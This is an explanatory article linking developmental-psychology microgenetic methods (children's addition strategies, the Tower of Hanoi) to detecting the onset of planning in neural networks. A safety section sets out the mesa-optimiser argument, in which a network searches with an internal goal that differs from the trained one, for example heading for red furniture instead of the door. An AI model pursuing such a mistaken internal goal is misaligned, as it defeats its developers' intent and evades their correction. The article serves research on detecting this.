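# How to tell when a learning system begins to plan: microgenetic studies and neural network training

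## What it means for a learner to begin planning

Microgenetic research is a branch of developmental psychology in which investigators observe a learner many times while the learner's way of solving a problem is changing. Most of it concerns how children replace an old way of doing something, such as adding numbers or memorising a set of pictures, with a new one. Artificial neural networks also change as they learn. A network starts training with no useful skill and may finish it able to solve puzzles or play chess. There is evidence that some networks come to plan, meaning that they compute what would follow from possible actions before producing one. Nobody programs that ability in, so researchers need methods for observing change to find out when it appears and what it replaces. Psychologists have worked on such methods for decades, but how far they apply to the training of a network is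 an open question.

The puzzle game Sokoban illustrates the change. The player moves around a walled grid, pushing boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A beginner pushes a box, sees it stick, restarts and pushes it another way. After some weeks of practice, the same person sits still for half a minute and then solves the level without pausing. The person began to plan at some point in those weeks, but a record of only the first and last sessions doesn't show when, how quickly, or whether the person also kept the old habit of trying moves.

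### Two senses of trial and error

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that stay fixed from one input to the next, and its activations are the intermediate results it computes for a particular input. Training adjusts the weights, usually by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the network's error on some examples, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. In reinforcement learning, the network takes actions, such as moves in a game, and the program adjusts the weights to make actions that led to reward more likely.

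Loosely speaking, training is trial and error, since the network produces an output and is then corrected. Updates work the same way throughout a training run, but the computation that turns a position into a move may change. Early on, a Sokoban network's weights might simply link a box beside a target to a push. Later weights might produce activations that trace a chain of future pushes, cancel a chain that ends in a corner, and pass on the first push of a better one. Trial and error would then have produced planning that happens in the fraction of a second before a single move, while training would continue by trial and error over millions of moves.

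Planning is harder to distinguish from learning by trial in a child than in a neural network. A child who slides a piece to see what happens may be learning from the result, using the board to try moves that a planner would imagine, or both. With a network, researchers can freeze the weights, so that no such learning takes place, and examine what the network computes before each action.

### Planning and its rivals

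Five terms need fixed meanings, because researchers use them loosely:

- A *strategy* is a procedure for solving a kind of problem that an observer can tell apart from other procedures for the same problem.
- A *heuristic* is a rule that picks an action from present features without working out its consequences, such as "push the box nearest to a target".
- *Look-ahead* means representing and using future moves or states when choosing the present one. It may follow a single line of play without weighing any alternative.
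- *Planning* means choosing an action by forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences before acting.
- *Search* is planning that generates and compares several possible continuations step by step.

Heuristics and search can work together. Strong chess programs, for example, use learned heuristics to choose which lines to search. A person can plan on paper, and a language model can plan in the text it writes before its answer. Latent planning, which takes place in a network's activations and never appears in its output, is harder to detect.

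*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) defines planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting under their influence. Earlier definitions in the field assumed an explicit world model, a component that predicts what the environment will do next. Bush and colleagues dropped that requirement because the networks they wanted to examine have no such component, so a system may predict consequences by any means. A network that reproduces a memorised sequence of moves still doesn't qualify, because it hasn't evaluated them. Nor does a network whose activations happen to contain its likely next five moves if no later computation uses them, because the apparent plan doesn't influence what the network does.

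Other definitions are stricter. Conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, use "search" only for an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser only if it searches for options that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A network might meet the three conditions without such an objective, so evidence of planning is not necessarily evidence of an internal goal.

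A good score does not establish planning either. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. One player might follow a list: complete a line if possible, otherwise block the opponent's line, otherwise make a double threat, and so on. Another might work through every continuation to the end of the game and pick a move that cannot lose. Neither ever loses, so you cannot tell them apart by their results. But if the game changes so that completing a line loses, the first player's top rule makes it lose, while the second only has to reverse the test at the end of each continuation. The difference matters in practice because how a network copes with novel situations depends on whether it has learned heuristics or a planning process, as Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) observe in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*.

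Success in new situations is better evidence of planning than a score on familiar ones, but simple procedures can also work in new situations. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a note on work at the research organisation FAR AI, describes a network trained on nine-by-nine mazes and then applied to a 33-by-33 maze. Dead-end filling needs no comparison of routes. A square with walls on three sides cannot lie on the way from start to finish, so the procedure blocks it, which may turn the next square into a dead end, and so on until only the route remains. Such a procedure would also benefit from extra computation, because long dead ends take more rounds to fill. A thinking-time benefit, meaning better performance when a system gets extra computation before it must act, therefore suggests planning but does not establish it. The note still calls the maze network "technically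 a learned optimizer", because it can connect any two points, so even people who work on these systems differ on what counts as planning.

### The microgenetic method

The psychologists Robert Siegler and Kevin Crowley describe three features of microgenetic studies in *The microgenetic method* (1991). Investigators observe individual children throughout the period of change. The frequency of observations is high relative to the rate of change, so a skill that changes within days needs much more frequent sessions than one that changes over a year. Investigators then analyse the observations trial by trial to infer the process that produced the change.

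Flynn, Pine and Lewis (2006), in *The microgenetic method – time for change?*, contrast this with more common designs, which compare age groups at one time or retest the same people at long intervals, and which treat individual variation as noise. As an example of what those designs can miss, they cite a study in which Schlagmüller and Schneider gave children aged 8 to 12 a set of twenty picture cards to memorise, in nine sessions over eleven weeks, and recorded how the children arranged them. The children jumped from random arrangement to nearly perfect sorting, although psychologists had assumed that children's use of sorting as a memory aid grows gradually with age. If children jump at different ages, their average rises smoothly even though no child's own record does. Conversely, some abilities that seemed to appear abruptly have turned out to change gradually and unevenly. That pattern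 is closer to what Siegler, in Science News' *Learning in Waves*, calls overlapping waves than to a staircase.

Close observation can also reveal signs of change that scores miss. Flynn and colleagues describe a study by Pine and colleagues of children learning how objects balance. Before any teaching, about a third of the children talked about one element of the task while their hands indicated another. These children scored no better than the rest at the start. But among the children who only watched an adult solve the problems, those who improved were more likely to have shown this mismatch between speech and gesture.

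Flynn and colleagues credit Siegler with five questions that such studies can put to any change:

- *Path*: does the learner move to a different kind of solution, or get better at the same one?
- *Rate*: is the change sudden or slow?
- *Breadth*: does it stay within one domain or extend to others?
- *Variability*: how much does one learner's behaviour vary across similar tasks, and do different learners change in similar ways?
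- *Source*: what do the changes suggest about their cause?

Repeated testing in microgenetic studies bores children and gives them practice, so investigators need control groups to separate the effect of the study from the development they want to study. According to a definition on Lancaster University's *Microgenetic method* page, change under such intensive conditions may differ from change over a longer period, but the two appear comparable apart from the time they take. With networks, researchers can avoid the practice problem by testing a saved copy, which leaves the training run untouched.

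### Checkpoints, seeds, probes and interventions

That saved copy, called a checkpoint, records the network's weights at one point in training. A series of checkpoints serves the same purpose as a series of sessions with a child, and how closely they are spaced matters in the same way. Bush and colleagues saved one after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of a Sokoban network's training. Unlike child psychologists, researchers who study networks can also restart training several times from the same checkpoint, varying one factor such as the order of the data, and compare the resulting networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, calls this a forked-run experiment.

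A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights. Runs with different seeds are like different learners given the same training, so a finding from one seed describes only one learner. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a single Sokoban network in detail and then checked their results on four others trained independently.

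To look inside a checkpoint, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a Sokoban network represents where a box will go. They record its activations in many positions, label each position with what the network later did, and fit a formula that predicts the label from the activations. In a linear probe the formula is

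ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers that the fitting procedure chooses, and g converts the result into a prediction ŷ.

High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, though perhaps not if the probe is flexible enough to work out the answer itself. One check is to train a second probe on random labels; the gap between the two accuracies measures how much the result depends on the activations. Bush and colleagues trained comparison probes on the raw board to see how well a probe could predict the future moves without the network. Even a well-controlled probe does not show that the network uses the information, as Barez and colleagues stress, since later stages of the computation may ignore it. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, either. The way a network encodes information also drifts during training, so a probe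 fitted at one checkpoint becomes less accurate at another, and a careless reader could mistake this drop for a loss of ability.

Interventions test use. Researchers change the activations and watch the behaviour. If w is the direction that a probe has found, they can delete the information along it by computing

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which leaves everything at right angles to w as it was. A drop in performance indicates that the network relied on what they removed. They can also add a direction, for example the one that stands for "push this box left", and see whether the box takes another route. Random directions of the same size make a good control, because any large disturbance may alter behaviour. An intervention with no effect is hard to interpret, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere, and a successful one demonstrates influence without revealing the whole mechanism.

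Probes mainly test whether a system forms plans, and interventions mainly test whether those plans affect its actions. The remaining condition, that the system evaluates its plans, is the hardest of the three to establish. For evidence of evaluation, Bush and colleagues relied largely on examples in which a plan changed after running into an obstacle.

### Why the onset of internal search matters to AI safety

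The safety interest goes back to the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well on a criterion the programmers chose. The network it produces need not be an optimiser. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle because somebody optimised its design, but the cap doesn't optimise anything. Training could also produce a network that searches over plans using a criterion inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below".

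Why would training favour such a thing? The paper offers a small model. An environment contains N different situations, each needing its own way of acting, and training has P units of optimising effort to spend. It can spend all of them tuning responses, which gives each situation P/N. Or it can spend f(x) of them building a search procedure that supplies x units afresh in every situation, and then each situation gets

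(P − f(x))/N + x.

As an invented example, let P be 1,000 units, and suppose a search procedure that supplies x units to each situation takes 50x units to build. With 10 situations, tuning alone gives each one 100 units, while putting everything into search gives each one 20. With 1,000 situations, tuning gives each one a single unit and search still gives 20, so search does better when situations are more diverse. The paper describes this as a toy model, and its assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy excludes heuristics that work across many of them.

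In the same paper, Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason why training might not produce a search procedure. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, so it can reach such a procedure only if unfinished versions already help. They suspected that much of the procedure might have to be in place before performance improved at all. If so, training may never produce it, or may do so only once parts have formed for other reasons. An observer watching the score would then have little warning before the procedure appeared.

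The danger is that the network's internal criterion may differ from the goal that training was meant to reward. Suppose that training rewards a network for reaching the door of a maze, and that every door is red. A network that searches for routes to red objects will receive full reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it will navigate competently to the furniture. If researchers could date the onset of search, they could look for such a criterion from that checkpoint onwards, before the network met a situation that exposed the error.

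In 2019 the argument was theoretical, and its proponents expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of the day. A small example has since appeared, a Sokoban network with 1.28 million weights that Taufeeque and colleagues call a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" in their slides. *Pacing outside the box*, a post about FAR AI's Sokoban research, says the longer-term aim is to detect such networks automatically and understand their goals. The network only puts boxes on targets, so it poses no danger. It supports the claim that search can arise without anyone building it in, but it neither strengthens nor weakens the claim about mistaken goals.

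Researchers disagree about how widely the argument applies. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) extends it to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one trained only to predict the next word. Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper, is less worried about that case. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger argues that training on prediction alone should produce a predictor, not an agent, and puts the chance of a catastrophic problem from this source at 1–5%, down from 5–10%. Hubinger is more worried about reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, because succeeding at them requires steadily pursuing a goal. Hubinger had put that risk at 20–25% in early 2024, and thought at the time of writing that developers had done little training of this sort but were moving towards it. These estimates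 are one researcher's judgements, and no experiment has yet established them.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) object that language models are not optimisers before reinforcement learning and that making them act like optimisers takes considerable effort. They gave models the same tasks repeatedly and divided the errors into bias, a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong result, and variance, inconsistency between results. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. They also trained networks to imitate each step of an optimiser minimising a simple mathematical function. They found that as the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over a long sequence. Failures on hard tasks may therefore look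 more like accidents than like the skilled pursuit of a wrong goal. But these experiments measure only outputs, and a network that searched internally with unreliable predictions would also make inconsistent errors. The results are therefore much better evidence about how dangerous internal search would be than about whether it is present.

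## Children discovering new ways to do arithmetic

Many findings about how one strategy replaces another come from studies of children adding small numbers. Adding involves no planning in the sense defined above, but children often count aloud or on their fingers, so an observer can watch the procedure and identify the problem on which it changes. Researchers would like to do the same with a network.

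To add 3 + 6, a child using the *sum strategy* puts up three fingers while counting "1, 2, 3", puts up six more while counting "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6", and then counts all nine from one. That makes 18 counts. A child using the *min strategy* starts at the larger number and counts on, "6, 7, 8, 9", which takes three counts after the starting number. For any a + b, the sum strategy takes 2(a + b) counts, while the min strategy takes only as many as the smaller, or minimum, number. In the *shortcut sum*, which falls between the two, the child counts once from one to nine. Children also use *retrieval*, or remembering the answer. *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* (Jones and VanLehn, 1991) reports that schools teach the sum strategy but children appear to invent the min strategy themselves.

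### Eight children over eleven weeks

Robert Siegler and Eric Jenkins set out to observe that invention and reported the results in a 1989 book, *How Children Discover New Strategies*. They looked for four- and five-year-olds who could add by the sum strategy and by retrieval but showed no knowledge of the min strategy, even on problems where it would have helped. Eight such children practised addition for 11 weeks. *A Computational Model of Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discovery* (Siegler and Araya, 2005) describes about three sessions a week with seven problems in each, though some other accounts describe weekly interviews. Each child solved 140 to 210 problems.

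The investigators classified every trial separately. They filmed the children at work and asked after each answer, "How did you solve that problem?" They needed both kinds of evidence because the children's accounts were not always accurate. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988), an early report on the study, mentions children who said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number. The experimenter also told the children whether each answer was right and gave a gold star for correct ones, so the sessions trained the children as well as measuring their performance.

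Seven of the eight children came to use the min strategy. According to the early report, some first used it within five sessions and others only between the 25th and the 30th. All eight used the shortcut sum, and most began using it shortly before they discovered the min strategy. The shortcut sum makes sense as an intermediate step, because the child still starts from one but no longer counts everything twice.

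Siegler and Jenkins found little else that could have triggered the discovery. Children took longer than usual on the problem where they first used the min strategy and on the one just before, but these problems were not especially hard. They included 2 + 5, 4 + 1 and 3 + 1, and some children had already solved the same problem correctly by an older method. The children were changing their procedures while succeeding, which theories of the time had trouble explaining. Many computer models of learning changed their procedures only at an *impasse*, when no available step would achieve the current goal. The children also didn't try flawed procedures, such as counting the first number twice, before they discovered the min strategy.

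After discovering the min strategy, children were slow to use it more often, even those who explained that it saved counting or praised themselves for a "smart answer". In the eighth week the investigators introduced challenge problems such as 2 + 23, which these children could not solve by the sum strategy but could solve easily by counting on from 23. Within two sessions, the min strategy's share of all trials involving counting rose from 15% to 65%. Its use kept growing in the last three weeks, when the problems were mixed. Dating the strategy's discovery from when it became a child's usual method would therefore have put it weeks too late for some children.

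It is less clear whether challenge problems also help children discover the strategy. Siegler claimed in an early report that they did, but Siegler and Araya later wrote that children who had not yet found the min strategy tended to give up on them. In *Strategy Discovery in Kindergartners Solving Addition Problems*, Grupe and Bray (1997) followed 27 kindergartners through two sessions a week for 12 weeks. Half of the problems used only small numbers, a quarter included one larger number, and a quarter were challenge problems. The children made equal numbers of discoveries on the three types, but small-number problems were twice as common as either other type, so each harder problem was about twice as likely to produce a discovery. The children mostly answered correctly on the trials where they discovered the strategy, so failure was not necessary, though difficulty may have helped. Grupe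 and Bray's percentages for the original study imply that only two of its seven discoveries came on harder problems, but seven discoveries are too few to settle the question.

### Why average times misled researchers

For about 15 years before this study, psychologists had widely believed that first and second graders always added by the min strategy. They had inferred this from solution times. If a child counts on from the larger number, the time should be

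t = c + k × (the smaller number),

where c is the time needed to start and answer, and k is the time per count. Average times fitted this line well in both Europe and North America.

For a 1987 article, *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies*, Siegler timed children and also asked them how they had solved each problem. The average times again fitted the min formula, but the children reported using the min strategy on only 36% of trials. They described five strategies, and most children reported at least three. When Siegler sorted the trials by reported strategy, the formula accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times on min trials, more than in the pooled data, but less than 40% for any other strategy.

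Average solution times can fit a model that describes only a minority of trials. Suppose ten children solve three problems that each add up to nine. Retrieval takes 2 seconds. Counting everything always takes 10 seconds because the total is the same. The min strategy takes 3 seconds plus 1 second per count. More children remember the answer to the easiest problem, and more count everything on the hardest.

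| Problem | Children who retrieve (2 s) | Children who count everything (10 s) | Children who use the min strategy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 1 | 5 | 1 | 4, taking 4 s | 3.6 s |
| 7 + 2 | 4 | 2 | 4, taking 5 s | 4.8 s |
| 6 + 3 | 3 | 3 | 4, taking 6 s | 6.0 s |

The average time rises by exactly 1.2 seconds for each unit of the smaller number, which fits the min formula perfectly. Yet six in ten children never use the min strategy, and those who do take 1 second per count. The rest of the slope comes from the changing mix of strategies. A network's average score could mislead in the same way if it searched in some positions and followed a heuristic in others.

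### Overlapping waves

Psychologists have often pictured development as a staircase, with a child using one way of thinking for a time and then stepping up to the next. Siegler (2002), in *Microgenetic studies of self-explanation*, cites the title of Robbie Case's 1992 book *The Mind's Staircase* as an explicit example of this metaphor. Overlapping waves theory instead holds that a child knows several strategies for a task at any time. With experience, the child uses some strategies more often and others less, adds new ones, and may stop using old ones.

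Studies of addition support the theory well. When investigators presented the same single-digit problem twice within a short time, about a third of children used a different strategy the second time. Learning does not explain this, because in almost half of the pairs where one strategy was more advanced, children used the more advanced one first. Old strategies also last into college, where students still count up from one of the numbers or break the problem into easier parts on 10–30% of single-digit problems.

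For each problem, children tend to pick the fastest and easiest strategy that gives them a good chance of being right. Four- and five-year-olds usually remember the answer to 2 + 1 but count out 4 + 5. First graders use the min strategy most often on problems like 2 + 9, where counting up from 9 saves the most work.

The overlapping waves theory is hard to test when it is only a picture of rising and falling curves. De Bordes, Boom and colleagues (2019) applied a statistical version in *Modelling children's Gear task strategy use with the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model*. The model places each child on a single scale of sophistication, inferred from the child's behaviour, and the probability of using each strategy rises and then falls along that scale. They asked 66 Dutch children aged about 11 which way the last gear in a chain would turn. Some traced the motion from gear to gear, while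 a more abstract method is to check whether the number of gears is odd or even. The strategies fell into the expected order, although individual children sometimes slipped back or skipped one. The model suits only strategies that have such an order.

How long strategies overlap varies a good deal. Siegler's summary of about 50 microgenetic studies, reported by Science News, found that learning is usually gradual and includes retreats. The same article describes Martha Alibali's research on problems such as 3 + 5 + 4 = __ + 4. Most children who received instruction changed haltingly. Abrupt change occurred mainly in children who began with only one or two strategies and were then taught a procedure, and these children did much worse on later problems with multiplication. *A microgenetic/cross-sectional study of matrix completion* (Siegler and Svetina, 2002) found that when children filled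 in the missing cell of a pattern, the correct strategy became dominant quite quickly after its first use. Overlap is often long, but observers can't assume they will have weeks to catch a change.

### How SCADS chooses and discovers strategies

A theory of overlapping strategies has to explain how a child picks a strategy on a given trial and where new strategies come from. Shrager and Siegler (1998) offered a computer simulation that explains both, called SCADS (Strategy Choice and Discovery Simulation). Unlike a neural network, it is a program with explicit rules and running records.

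SCADS keeps a record of how fast and how accurate each strategy has been on all problems, on problems with similar features, and on the particular problem. These records determine the strategy's strength. The probability of choosing strategy i on problem p is its share of the total:

P(i, p) = S(i, p) / [S(1, p) + S(2, p) + … + S(n, p)],

where S is strength and n is the number of available strategies. Suppose that on 3 + 6 the sum strategy has strength 6, retrieval 2 and a newly discovered min strategy 2. The program will choose the min strategy on 20% of trials. If good results raise its strength to 6 while the others stay the same, its share becomes 6/14, or 43%. The new strategy has improved threefold, but the program still uses something else most of the time. A new strategy with no record would have little chance of selection, so the program gives it temporary "novelty points" until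 it has built up a record.

An earlier simulation that Siegler described in 1988 shows how such records produce sensible choices. The min strategy takes one count on 9 + 1 and five on 5 + 5, while counting from one takes ten on both. Young children find it harder to start counting from an arbitrary number than from one, and the simulation includes this difficulty. The shorter count easily outweighs it on 9 + 1 but not at first on 5 + 5, so for a while the program, like children, mostly counts from one there. Retrieval works by a similar competition among possible answers. If "3" holds 80% of the associative strength attached to 2 + 1, the program retrieves it 80% of the time. It gives the answer only if the link is strong enough, and otherwise chooses a strategy again.

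Discovery in SCADS depends on spare attention. At first, carrying out a strategy takes up most of the program's limited attention. As practice makes each step more reliable, more attention is available for examining the record of what the program has just done. SCADS then applies two rules to that record. One deletes redundant steps, and the other finds an order of steps that gives better results and makes it fixed. Starting from the sum strategy, the program detects that it counts every finger twice, and removing one of the counts gives the shortcut sum. With that strategy, starting with the larger number is quicker and more accurate. The program then drops the count up to the larger number, which leaves the min strategy.

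The same rules could also produce nonsense, so SCADS tests each proposal before using it. A valid procedure must represent both numbers and include both in the total. Siegler and Jenkins had suggested that children have a similar "goal sketch". To test this, Siegler and Crowley had five-year-olds watch a puppet add in various ways and judge how smart each way was. Children who did not yet use the min strategy rated it much smarter than counting the first number twice, and slightly smarter than the sum strategy they used themselves.

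The program discovered the min strategy on all 30 of its runs, always after the shortcut sum, and was slow to generalise it until it was given challenge problems. This close match to children's behaviour shows that the program's mechanisms are sufficient to produce it, but not that children use them, since Shrager and Siegler designed the program with these findings in mind.

Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland (2014), in *Two Plus Three Is Five*, object that SCADS does not explain how children would acquire the knowledge in the filter before mastering addition. They also point out that its strategies change much faster than children's. Their own model has no filter and learns by reinforcement. It starts with the sum strategy and a weak tendency to keep counting, since children already know how to count. After counting the first number, it sometimes continues to the total instead of starting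 again from one, which produces the shortcut sum. Later it recalls the result of counting out one number without doing the counting, and rewards that arrive sooner favour dealing with the larger number first. Together, these changes produce the min strategy. The model made errors on 13.4% of trials, compared with 15% for the children, and avoided absurd procedures such as counting one number twice.

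Hansen and colleagues tested only sums up to five and did not include challenge problems, so their model has passed fewer tests than SCADS. The model selects one action at a time and does not represent "the min strategy" as a unit. An observer gives that name to a sequence of actions afterwards. On 13% of trials, the model also used a hybrid procedure that investigators had not reported in children, perhaps because their coding scheme would have counted it as the sum strategy. For research on networks, this raises the possibility that strategies that look distinct in behaviour may be combinations of shared parts, and that categories chosen in advance may hide intermediate forms.

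### A shortcut that children used before they reported it

Verbal reports are less useful if a child can use a strategy without being able to describe it. In *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, Siegler and Stern (1998) studied this with inversion problems of the form a + b − b. A child who sees that the 16s cancel in 18 + 16 − 16 can answer 18 without adding or subtracting.

Bisanz and LeFevre had already found a way to detect this shortcut from solution times. A larger b should slow down children who calculate, but not those who use the shortcut. As a group, children of every age tested solved inversion problems faster than ordinary ones, but only about 40% of first to fourth graders relied on the shortcut. Others calculated everything, or added b on their fingers and then put those fingers down all at once, a method called *negation*.

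Siegler and Stern tested 39 German second graders and continued with the 31 who did not use the shortcut in the first session. The study ran for eight weekly sessions. In four of them, half the children received only inversion problems (the blocked condition), while the rest received equal numbers of inversion problems and ordinary problems of the form a + b − c (the mixed condition). After each answer, the children said how they got it.

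The times fell into two clear groups, with 92% either 4 seconds or less, or 8 seconds or more. Siegler and Stern took answers within 4 seconds as evidence of the shortcut, since these children could hardly have added and subtracted so quickly. If a child answered that fast but claimed to have calculated, they classified the trial as an *unconscious shortcut*. The children's visible behaviour supported the division, as they showed signs of calculating on 80% of the trials classified as calculation and on none of those classified as the shortcut.

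Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they reported using it, and their reports followed a few trials later. In the blocked condition, solution times averaged 12 seconds on the three trials before the first unconscious use and 2.7 seconds on that first use. Times did not change when the children began to report the shortcut. On the three trials just before the first report, 80% of solutions used the shortcut unconsciously, compared with 9% over the whole experiment.

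The children probably did not conceal the shortcut deliberately, even if it felt like cheating. Siegler and Araya point out that the same children usually reported it within three to five trials, so they were neither unwilling nor unable to describe it. "Unconscious" here means only that the child did not put the method into words. The result is most secure as a finding about what children reported, since even honest reports can lag behind a change of procedure.

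Children also used the new strategy inconsistently. A week after children in the blocked condition first reported the shortcut, fewer than 35% of them used it on any of the first four problems, but by the end of that session more than 90% were using it again. In the sixth session, the blocked group reported the shortcut on 69% of inversion problems and the mixed group on 25%. When both groups received mixed problems in the seventh session, the figures were 34% and 32%. How often children used the shortcut therefore depended heavily on the surrounding problems, so the same child could have looked like an expert in one session and a beginner in another.

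The final session included problems where the principle applies, such as a − b + b, and others that only look similar, such as a + b + b. Children from the blocked condition used the shortcut on 65% of the first kind and 66% of the second. Many of them may have learned only to give the first number whenever the other two matched. That rule gives the right answer to a − b + b, so, as with the two tic-tac-toe players, the difference could be seen only by changing the task. Children from the mixed condition used the shortcut less often but more selectively, on 38% of the first kind and 28% of the second.

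Siegler and Araya extended SCADS to reproduce these results. The new model has only two strategies, calculation and the shortcut, but the shortcut can interrupt calculation. At first the model works through a problem from left to right. With practice, it gains enough spare capacity to interrupt itself near the end, after adding the first two numbers, and detect that the last two are equal. An observer would call this negation. Each success makes the shortcut easier to trigger, first when attention is on the last number and then when it is further left, so interruptions come earlier. Eventually the model compares the last two numbers before calculating anything.

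Whether it can report a strategy depends on a separate quantity,

V = d × n,

where d is the duration of the strategy's longest step and n is the number of times the model has used it. The model can describe the strategy only if V exceeds a threshold, which varies randomly from trial to trial. As an invented example, let the threshold stay at 2. If the longest step in calculating takes 10 seconds, the model can report calculation from its first use. If the longest step in the shortcut takes half a second, V does not pass 2 until the fifth use. The first four uses count as unconscious.

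In 50 runs, the model generated all nine patterns that Siegler and Araya had set out to explain. The fit was imperfect, because 30% of runs in the blocked condition went straight to a reported shortcut without an unconscious phase. Siegler and Araya also added mechanisms specifically to account for these data, and a different set might have worked as well. Even so, the model shows that behaviour can change sharply without a sharp change in the process that produces it. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes the shortcut as appearing suddenly in behaviour but resulting from slow changes in activation and attention. For a network, this means a jump in performance at one checkpoint would not prove that the mechanism behind it had appeared all at once.

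### Objections to the method

Repeated testing gives people practice, which can cause the change that a study measures. Salthouse and Tucker-Drob (2008) warn in *Implications of Short-Term Retest Effects for the Interpretation of Longitudinal Change* that some change observed in adults may reflect earlier experience with the tests. They suggest comparing long studies with ones that retest people after a very short interval, when little else could have changed.

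In the addition study, practice was meant to cause discovery, so the study can show how children discover the min strategy with practice but not when they would have found it without any. Siegler and Stern addressed the objection better by assigning children to the two conditions at random and testing both groups equally often. Testing alone therefore cannot explain why the blocked group found the shortcut sooner, although it may have sped up discovery in both groups.

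Asking children how they solved a problem might also change how they solve the next one. Siegler maintains that such reports are valid and do not affect strategy use in children as young as five. The evidence for validity is strong because reported strategies predict solution times so well, but it is less certain that asking has no effect. In *Explanation and Generalization in Young Children's Strategy Learning*, Crowley and Siegler found that explanations helped children keep using a new strategy when old ones competed with it, whether the children produced the explanations or learned them from the experimenter. Saying "I counted from five" is less demanding than explaining why a method works, but the two may overlap. If asking did have this effect in the addition study, it would have made the min strategy spread faster. The strategy still spread slowly, so that finding stands, but the exact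 timing is more doubtful.

Siegler and Svetina gave 135 Slovenian children the pattern-completion task to test whether change under such intensive conditions resembles ordinary development. The changes in six-year-olds over seven sessions were highly similar to the differences between six- and seven-year-olds. During the sessions, the children's errors became more varied shortly before they discovered the correct strategy, a change that a record of only right and wrong answers would not have shown. The study is good evidence of this resemblance for one task and one year of development, but it does not establish that every intensive study reproduces ordinary change.

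According to Lancaster University's page on the method, some critics go further and say that it blurs the distinction between learning and development. Siegler rejects a sharp distinction because he considers everyday learning central to development. Whether one accepts his reply depends on one's theory of childhood, and more data of this kind would probably not settle the dispute.

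## From trial and error to a recursive plan in the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks and pegs, can involve planning, unlike children's addition. People tend to start by trial and error, and some later work out a sequence of moves before touching a disk. Psychologists have recorded a few people making this change.

### The same moves for different reasons

The puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C. A stack of disks sits on A with the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to rebuild it on C. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. Disk 1 is the smallest.

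Beginners typically use *guided trial and error*, which has two rules: never move the same disk twice in a row, and never return a disk to the peg it just left. In the *recursive strategy*, the solver starts with the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg, C. If other disks block its move, the solver sets a goal of moving the largest of them to the peg not involved in that move. The solver then repeats this process for the blocking disk until some disk is free to move.

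| Move | Guided trial and error | Recursive strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disk 1 to C | Only disk 1 can move. B or C is a guess. | 3 must go to C, so 2 must go to B, so 1 must go to C. |
| 2. Disk 2 to B | Disk 1 has just moved, and 2 fits only on B. | This meets the goal for 2. |
| 3. Disk 1 to B | Disk 2 has just moved, and 1 may not return to A. | 1 is in the way on C, so it must go to B. |
| 4. Disk 3 to C | No other disk may move. | This meets the goal for 3. |
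| 5. Disk 1 to A | Disk 3 has just moved, and 1 may not return to C. | 2 must go to C, so 1 must go to A. |
| 6. Disk 2 to C | No other disk may move. | This meets the goal for 2. |
| 7. Disk 1 to C | Disk 2 has just moved, and 1 may not return to B. | Only 1 remains. |

A solver who follows the two rules and guesses the first move correctly makes the same moves as the recursive solver. After the first move, the rules permit only one move at each step, so the solver has nothing else to guess. With three disks, a solver who starts by moving the smallest disk to peg B makes the mirror-image moves and rebuilds the tower on the wrong peg. The recursive solver can work out where the smallest disk should go first, which is C for three disks and, with one more step of the same reasoning, B for four.

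The strategy is called recursive because it solves a large tower by solving smaller ones. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves disk n, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1,

which gives 7 moves for three disks and 31 for five.

Guided trial and error is a heuristic. The recursive strategy is a form of planning, because the solver builds a chain of moves and checks whether each is possible before making the first. It isn't search, because the solver builds only one chain and doesn't compare alternatives. As with the two tic-tac-toe players, perfect play doesn't reveal which method a person used, and they may have used neither. Goldwater's lecture notes, *Cognitive Modeling*, list rote learning among the strategies that Herbert Simon distinguished for this puzzle in 1975.

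### Ninety minutes of thinking aloud

In 1979, Yuichiro Anzai and Herbert Simon published a record of one woman talking aloud as she worked on the five-disk puzzle for 90 minutes. Nobody taught her a method or told her how well she was doing. The instructions encouraged her to look for a good procedure, so she had a reason to keep thinking after she found a solution.

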